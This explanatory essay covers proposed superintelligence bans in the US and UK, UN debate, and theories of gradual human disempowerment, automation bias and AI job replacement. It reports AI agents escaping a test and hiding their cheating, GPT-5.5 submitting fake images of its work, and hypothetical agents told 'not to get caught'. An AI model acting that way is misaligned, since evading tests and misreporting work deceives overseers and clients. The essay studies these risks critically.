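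The bill's definition narrowed as it developed. In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably have covered systems already on sale. The September text, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and also any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither description specifies whether "human performance" means that of an ordinary person or of the best expert. If it means an ordinary person's, the ban would apply long before AI was superhuman.

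The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI probably used about twice that for GPT-4 in 2022, so the pause would also cover systems trained with much less computing than today's leading models. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

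The pause would therefore end for administrative reasons, whether or not scientists had learned to control superhuman AI. A president who disliked the law could lengthen the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or end it quickly by appointing people who would write weak rules. By contrast, the permanent ban, unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, sets no conditions for lifting it, so a later Congress that thought superhuman AI had become safe would have to repeal it.

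The bill is also meant to stop dangerous systems before they become superintelligent. Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify their own functions. But some current systems already have some of these traits. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in the summer tried to hide their cheating. Depending on how officials interpreted deception, the ban could apply to much of today's AI.

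### The case against a ban

Opponents of sweeping limits mainly argue that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports Sanders's reply that Ronald Reagan managed to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison only partly helps Sanders, because Reagan did not scrap American missiles first and hope the Soviet Union would follow. The 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles on both sides, and each side let the other's inspectors in.

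The bill would make the government seek an international ban, but the American pause would start without one. The bill's supporters could defend this by quoting Trump, who told the United Nations that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, the United States could stop for a while without falling behind. But no lead is large enough to make a permanent ban safe if China never joins, so the argument supports the pause much better than the ban.

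Another objection is that nobody could meet the Statement's condition of a broad scientific consensus without first building a superhuman system. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe by flying them, and Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once such a system exists. Supporters of a ban can answer that researchers still have much to learn from weaker systems, including why they escape from tests, and that the crash of an early aircraft killed only a few people. But supporters should admit that the ban would become permanent in practice if safety research on weaker systems stopped producing results.

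A ban would also need an enforcer with unusual powers to inspect companies and close them down. A government with those powers might exempt its own military, so the ban would stop everyone except the people with the most weapons. This is a stronger objection to a badly written ban than to bans in general. The draft British bill, for example, applies to the state as well as to companies.

Some critics want regulation instead. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommends focusing on regulation and security. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Regulation would keep useful systems available, and legislators could adjust it as they learned more. But an agency that approved each model because it was only slightly more capable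 than the last could license the whole transition to superhuman AI without ever deciding whether it should happen.

### After the November elections

The Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but in November the Democrats won both chambers. Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though he doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests.

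The bill will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again, and they will need more votes than the Democrats have. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. A minority can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. These counts assume that every Democrat supports the bill, but many have not endorsed a ban.

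A milder law is more likely. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill regulating the most advanced models in early 2027, and that Trump might even sign it.

In November, voters made binding decisions about data centres, approving bans or restrictions in at least 38 places. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that is right, local voters will have done more to obstruct AI development than any national legislature. They were also willing to give up the taxes and construction jobs that a data centre brings.

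People may object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and would object to a steel mill for similar reasons, so these votes don't reliably show what they think of superhuman AI. The journalist Casey Newton, whose column Newsroom America summarises, warns that companies can move data centres to other states or countries. Even if many towns refused data centres, the only effect could be to change where they are built.

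### The British bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year after Labour won the election. On 8 September 2026, he introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

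The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, and it fits the fear behind the bill better than the American one, since it would not cover a brilliant medical system that threatened nobody. But it may be harder to test, because officials could not let a system try to defeat the state and would have to judge its abilities indirectly.

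ControlAI therefore also included earlier warning signs. The draft would restrict improvements in an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology, whenever the AI could do these things without real human direction. It would also forbid work towards automating AI research, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would begin. People who built a superintelligence deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have to order the model destroyed.

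Under the draft, developers could not use good intentions as a defense. This would take the decision away from individual companies, including those that sincerely believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers were considering narrower measures against threats to national security.

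Ministers were aware of the danger. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about a series of incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators had not intended. The government's own AI Security Institute was among the organisations reporting such incidents. But Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, also said that Britain must not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". This is a competitor's reasoning, even though Britain is far behind the United States and China.

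A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without the government's help, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. MPs were due to consider Sobel's bill again on 13 November. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first of its kind in the House of Commons, so MPs had apparently not properly debated the ban by then.

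### Three days at the United Nations

World leaders discussed the dangers of AI on three consecutive days in September 2026. On Monday the 21st, a group led by Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Reports have differed on the number of countries, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives it as 22, which is the number of people who signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, although the Call remained open to others.

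The signatories agreed that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents, and common standards. They also proposed that countries explore creating an international institution that could verify what developers were doing and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. They did not propose a ban or a pause. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, considered these good first steps but wanted binding oversight and investment in the technology to verify a deal that included both the United States and China.

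On Tuesday Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He called AI development a race and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

On Wednesday the heads of two of the companies in that race appeared before the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said people could lose control of the future to AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards.

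In making the appeal, the companies at least admitted that they should not be deciding alone, although a sceptic might think they were asking for rules they knew governments would not make. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the companies "because they are right", and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Two weeks earlier, his government had declined to support Sobel's ban. Britain could consistently want common standards and reject a ban, but only a ban would have stopped anyone in Britain from building superhuman AI.

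Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed exclusive technological alliances and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely but make a later ban harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The United States and China can each veto binding Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not impose controls on either.

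Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks a common interest could lead governments to overcome such differences. In a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, Browne (2026) argues that no state benefits if anyone develops a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This is a good argument for governments that believe nobody could control the technology. Trump, in his remark about winning, assumed that the winner would be in control. Unless he and Xi Jinping come to doubt that, they have much less reason to agree to a ban.

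### Who can say no

The attempts differ in how far they have got and in who can block them.

| Attempt | Position in early December 2026 | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A public demand with no legal force | Any government, by ignoring it |
| Citizens' assembly | A proposal | Any government, by not holding one or not acting on its advice |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Before Congress until 3 January | 41 senators, or the president with a third of either chamber |
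| British bill | Introduced, without government support | The government |
| Local limits on data centres | Approved by voters | Developers, by building elsewhere |
| Call for Control | A non-binding appeal from 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States or China, by staying out |

At least in the United States and Britain, many people have noticed what is happening, objected to it, and proposed laws to stop it, so the public is not passively accepting the transition. But it isn't yet making an active choice either. It lacks the power to decide, because a small number of officials can block every measure that would stop the leading developers.

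Those officials are making choices of their own. The US government showed in June that it can stop an AI company when it wants to, by withdrawing Anthropic's best models from the market. When Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause, he was stating a decision and giving a reason for it. Unlike companies, the administration is answerable to voters for that decision. But wanting to build superhuman AI before China does is not evidence that anyone has judged the world would be better off with it than without it. On that question, the American government may be accepting the transition passively too.

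Voters can replace officials who ignore them, but elections follow a fixed timetable, and Americans will not choose another president until November 2028. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI will probably have overtaken the best human AI researchers by then, unless someone already in office decides to slow it down.

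## How economic replacement could weaken human influence over institutions

Voters' power over officials depends on governments caring what voters want. Governments have had practical reasons to care, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI met these needs instead, people could lose their influence over governments and companies even if no machine rebelled and nobody decided to take that influence away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen.

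People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because they are needed. A baker who doesn't care about the neighbours still makes the bread they like because they can pay for it, and they can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook this influence because they have never lived without it.

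The danger in this account is that companies and ministries will give less attention to people as they need fewer of them. This can happen even if all the AI systems are obedient, with an insurer's AI settling claims exactly as the insurer wants and a ministry's AI drafting exactly the rules the minister asked for.

A loss of influence is much worse if people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a government that hands its benefits office to an AI has not permanently disempowered anyone if the next government can hire clerks again.

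### An economy that no longer needs workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work makes up about 60%. Most people can buy things only if someone pays them to work. As long as that is true, companies that want to make money mostly have to make things that ordinary people want.

Earlier machines did not break this connection. Calculators took over arithmetic, but accountants still had to know what to calculate, and weavers who lost their jobs to looms could look for work that machines couldn't do. AI might do that work too. Companies would have reasons to prefer it besides the fear that rivals would adopt it first. They could copy a good AI in minutes, whereas training a good engineer takes years, and they would avoid payroll taxes and workplace safety rules. Expectations could speed up the change. Students who expect AI to translate everything are unlikely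 to spend five years learning Japanese, so companies would find fewer translators to hire.

Workers may lose business first to people who use AI, and only later to AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that teams of people and AI could win business because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

Wages might give workers little warning of economic replacement. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. While wages are still rising, a worker could reasonably conclude that pessimism about automation was mistaken.

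In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome is easier to believe because it requires only that people's share of spending and decisions shrinks, while the severe one also requires governments to let their citizens go hungry in a very rich economy.

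### Culture without human carriers

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of followers. This limited the harm it could do, but only loosely, since Nazism killed tens of millions of people before it collapsed. AI could remove even that limit if it wrote most of what people read, chose who saw it, and increasingly produced material for other AI systems.

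One small example is Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it has spread partly because it is easy for models to imitate.

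Human culture could also flourish and still matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities have little power over the countries they live in.

The cultural part of the theory has the least evidence. Few people can say what it would mean for a culture to serve human interests, and people have often complained that new media were corrupting their neighbours. The economic and political arguments do not depend on the cultural one.

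### A state that no longer needs citizens

Historians have long connected political rights with governments' need for money and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to offer them a vote. Even dictators need police officers and soldiers who will obey them. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days when elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that an army of obedient machines would have carried out.

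AI could also make protest less effective by helping governments predict and prevent it. Laws might become so long and complicated that people would have to ask an AI what their rights were. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

Countries whose governments are funded by oil are the closest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that these governments have less reason to look after their citizens because they earn little from their citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But Saudi citizens have very little say in how they are governed, so their country is a good example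 of the milder outcome, in which people have money but not influence.

Norway, by contrast, became rich from oil in the 1970s and stayed one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Today's democracies would also have built their institutions before AI made them rich. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when hardly anyone's work is needed.

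### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check. They argue, for example, that if AI took people's jobs and voters made the government tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, this would relieve poverty by making people more dependent on the state. The government, which once needed its citizens' taxes, would now pay their incomes and could threaten to stop.

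Alaska shows on a small scale how this might work. It has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters could still punish politicians for this, but they could not cut off the state's oil income. *Position* therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help people. An early tax would be wise, but it would protect people in the long run only if later governments found it hard to repeal.

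Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government could protect people from AI-written propaganda by regulating what AI may publish, but this would give it more control over what its critics could say. Giving voters more direct power would help them restrain the government, but it would also make propaganda more effective.

Companies can use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking. AI companies already lobby against some regulation, and would have more to spend if they received a larger share of the economy's income.

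### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, even if no genes are involved. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

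Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their marketing. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other companies will imitate it. Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to become selfish in this way, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at other people's expense. They need not intend any harm, just as the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, intends none when it makes ants climb to the tops of blades of grass, where cattle eat them.

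But the three conditions show only that selection will happen, not that it will favour selfishness. They also hold for bread recipes and bicycles. Dog breeders selected for obedience over thousands of years. Today customers and courts decide which AI systems succeed, and hardly anyone would buy an agent that stole from its owner. If courts reliably fined companies more than their agents earned by breaking the law, more honest agents would spread faster.

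The best answer to this objection is that buyers can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that an AI that merely appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Selection also works faster when AIs can go through many generations in the time a court takes to hear one case. These points are good reasons to worry about deception but weaker evidence for a general drift towards selfishness. Hendrycks accepts that people could prevent such a drift if they coordinated enough.

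### Dependence that reinforces itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues explain why people might be unable to take back control even if they noticed they were losing it. A company might first use AI to write emails, then to run projects and whole departments, until the business moves too fast for human managers to follow. The company would then need more AI to keep up with the AI it already has and with its rivals' AI.

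Eventually, it could become impossible to switch AI systems off without great harm, just as nobody could shut down the electricity grid today without cutting power to hospitals and water pumps. The people who once did the AI's work would have retired or forgotten how, and a government that removed AI from its army would leave itself open to attack. Each step toward this dependence would have seemed sensible because it saved time or money.

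*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle in government. Officials come to see human debate as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, which makes human debate look even worse.

### An example with insurers

A small calculation shows how quickly competition could have this effect. Suppose that every insurer has a person approve each claim, until a few insurers with 1% of the market stop doing so. Their costs fall, and they grow by 15% a year while the others grow by 5%. The ratio between the two groups' sales starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.15/1.05 each year. The time in years until they are equal is:

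*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.05)

The answer is about 50 years. If the insurers without human approval grow by 55% a year, it is about 12.

| Market share without human approval | Years at 15% growth | Years at 55% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 12 |
| 90% | 75 | 17 |

In both cases, the change looks minor for about half the time. A parliament that acted once these insurers held 10% of the market would have 24 years in the slow case before they held half of it, but less than six in the fast case.

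In this example, the cautious insurers grow 5% a year for 50 years and end up more than eleven times as large as when they started. Their managers could truthfully report success throughout, even though the share of the market covered by human approval fell from 100% to 50%.

The example assumes that the difference in growth never changes, that no insurer changes its policy on human approval, and that customers don't mind its absence. Cautious insurers would probably copy their successful rivals long before 50 years had passed, which would speed up the change. Scandals over mistakes would slow it down. In the slow case, if the insurers without human approval lost half their business in a scandal every ten years, they would need almost two centuries to reach half the market, and if they lost 60% each time, they would never reach it. In the fast case, losing 60% every ten years would delay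 them by only about two years. Such scandals can therefore protect human oversight when the advantage of dropping it is modest, but they give little protection when the advantage is very large.

A law requiring every insurer to have a person approve each claim would change this result. If skipping approval was the only reason some insurers grew faster, all insurers would now grow at 5%, and those that had stopped asking for approval would stay at 1% of the market. No insurer would have to lose customers to keep human oversight.

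The law would have to cover what people actually do. A clerk who approves 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and is not really deciding anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. Countries face the same problem. If countries with such rules grew by 5% a year and countries without them by 15%, after ten years the first group's economies would have grown to 1.6 times their original size and the second group's to four times. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary unless countries agree on them.

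### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes the feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but leaves out the public resistance that would slow it. People respond to losing their jobs by joining unions, voting for new parties, and sometimes breaking machines, as the Luddites did in English textile mills in 1811 and 1812. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

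Outcomes may also differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls China's companies more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' view that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations about superhuman AI become strong enough to change how it develops. This reverses Sandberg's worry, because a frightening forecast may provoke people into preventing the predicted outcome. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a modest example.

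This criticism is right that the public is unlikely to be passive, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Soldiers defeated the Luddites, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. But farmers still needed labourers for the harvest, just as Hollywood studios needed writers. People whose work nobody needs could not put pressure on anyone by striking. People therefore have the most power to resist while AI has replaced only some of them, so they would have to act before the worst effects arrived.

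Differences between countries may not last either, as when Perry's ships pressured Japan to end its isolation. Jedlička himself does not rule out gradual disempowerment. He thinks it could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the people in power.

### Owners and voters

Another reply is that AI systems have no legal power of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through A-corps, a new kind of company with human owners. It answers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Owners would also not want an AI to pursue its own goals with the company's money.

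These powers are real, as the US government showed when it withdrew Anthropic's models in June. But people can lose the ability to use a power they still legally hold. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. Parliament never had to abolish the power, because monarchs came to depend on ministers who controlled the money and the votes. Voters who depended on AI for their income and information could be in a similar position.

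Most people could not rely on dividends to replace their wages or their influence, because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that Americans hold. Even large owners might lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and then lost power to entrepreneurs.

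Pensioners are a better example for the optimists. Most do no paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This shows that people can keep their influence after the economy stops needing them, at least while they vote in large numbers. But pensioners also have the support of working people, who expect to retire one day and don't want their parents to be poor. If nobody worked, everyone would have to rely on votes and laws alone to keep their influence.

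### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. For example, an AI might design a promising drug in a day, but doctors would still need years of clinical trials to find out whether it was safe.

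The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The essay argues that where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, partly because nobody can test a complicated model in every situation in which it will be used.

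Slow adoption would give people time to pass laws and correct mistakes, but in the insurance example it leads to the same outcome as fast adoption.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some delays. They favour institutional reforms such as faster drug testing, and think resistance to safe self-driving cars holds back progress. This is reasonable, but some delays exist because a person has to understand and approve a decision. A regulator could speed up drug trials by hiring more reviewers or by letting an AI approve the results, but only hiring reviewers would keep people's influence intact. Reformers would have to decide case by case whether a rule was meant to ensure human approval or whether that approval was just an obstacle.

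### What AI can replace so far

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can replace workers. It uses 240 real freelance projects from fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions, the freelancer's starting files and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and trained human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

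In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models are only part of the reason for this rise. By July, a second AI was playing a demanding client and sending the agents' poor work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. The $150 limit is three-quarters of what the freelancer charged for the median project.

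The index's 41% is the share of tested projects on which AI produced acceptable work, not the share of freelance work AI has taken. A client would still need someone to identify the unacceptable 59%. The index also leaves out work that is physical, requires talking to people, or can't be judged immediately. It tests separate projects, whereas an employee has to remember what a colleague said last month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

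AI is not yet good at that checking. The July update found that AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D model itself. This is the kind of apparent usefulness Hendrycks warned about, and a company that had replaced its human reviewers with AI could have paid for the work.

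### From work to political influence

The effects on employment are harder to see. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than 1%. But in August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Both findings could be right if companies mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. Both studies predate the models of 2026, though, so they can't show how an AI that completes 41% of projects affects jobs.

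Even perfect employment figures would not measure political influence. AI could replace many workers while voters still made their government share the gains. People could also keep their jobs but lose influence if AI wrote the laws and made the important decisions in companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking these changes directly, including how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated legislation has become.

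Tax revenue is a simpler sign of whether governments still need people. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, most of it from people's pay. By this measure, the government depends on its citizens' work about as much as it did before ChatGPT. If taxes on AI companies' profits began to replace that revenue, the change would show up in the yearly accounts, possibly while voters still had enough influence to respond.

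## How people hand decisions to AI without choosing to

People can lose control of a decision while it is still officially theirs to make. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and an employee checks each decision before it goes out, at a cost of £5 per check. If the AI is wrong once in 50 applications, the bank spends £250 for each mistake the employee finds, which is worthwhile if a mistake costs £1,000. If a better AI is wrong only once in 500, finding each mistake costs £2,500, and checking every application looks like a waste of money.

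The employee also gets worse at checking, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the bank's employee notices only half of the AI's mistakes, finding one costs £5,000. After months of approving decisions that were nearly all correct, the employee may glance at each application for only a few seconds, so that the approval the bank still requires becomes a formality. New staff may never learn to assess a loan themselves.

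Nobody at the bank chose to let AI make the final decision on loans. The bank also lost track of how often the AI was right, because it had learned this only from the employee's checks. If a recession raised the AI's error rate back to one in 50 applications, nobody would know that checking was worth the money again.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for other evidence or thinking a problem through. It can make people follow bad advice, or overlook a danger because no alarm went off. Researchers usually measure it by giving people a system that is wrong in certain cases, then comparing their mistakes with those of people who work on the same cases without the system.

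In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer that alerted them to most of the events they had to respond to. When the computer gave no alert for an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed the same events 3% of the time. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

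Training people to use AI does not reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average and the others 85%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Because the other doctors saw correct suggestions for those cases, part of the gap may reflect help they received rather than harm from the errors.

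People can also trust AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed 180 radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of them, but they gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. Their confidence may explain this, since they were doing work they did every day. In a 2025 survey of 319 people who use AI in their jobs, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that people reported less critical thinking if they trusted the AI more, and more if they trusted their own abilities more. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people who lose a skill may also lose the confidence to disagree with the AI.

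### Losing the skill

Some evidence suggests that experts lose skills in this way. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths on the screen, and used it for some patients but not others. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

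This was not a randomised trial, and the clinics also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the fall. A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students makes the effect more believable, although it tested learning a skill rather than losing one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some students use an ordinary chatbot while practising mathematics. These students solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but did 17% worse in an exam they sat without it. Other students used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. They solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm depended on how the chatbot helped, which a school or hospital can choose.

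### Personal decisions

People also consult chatbots at home about matters that no employer reviews. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it leads people to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the risk of these outcomes. An AI model rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a test, its ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

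Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or make up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write every word of their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one, and a few later regretted it.

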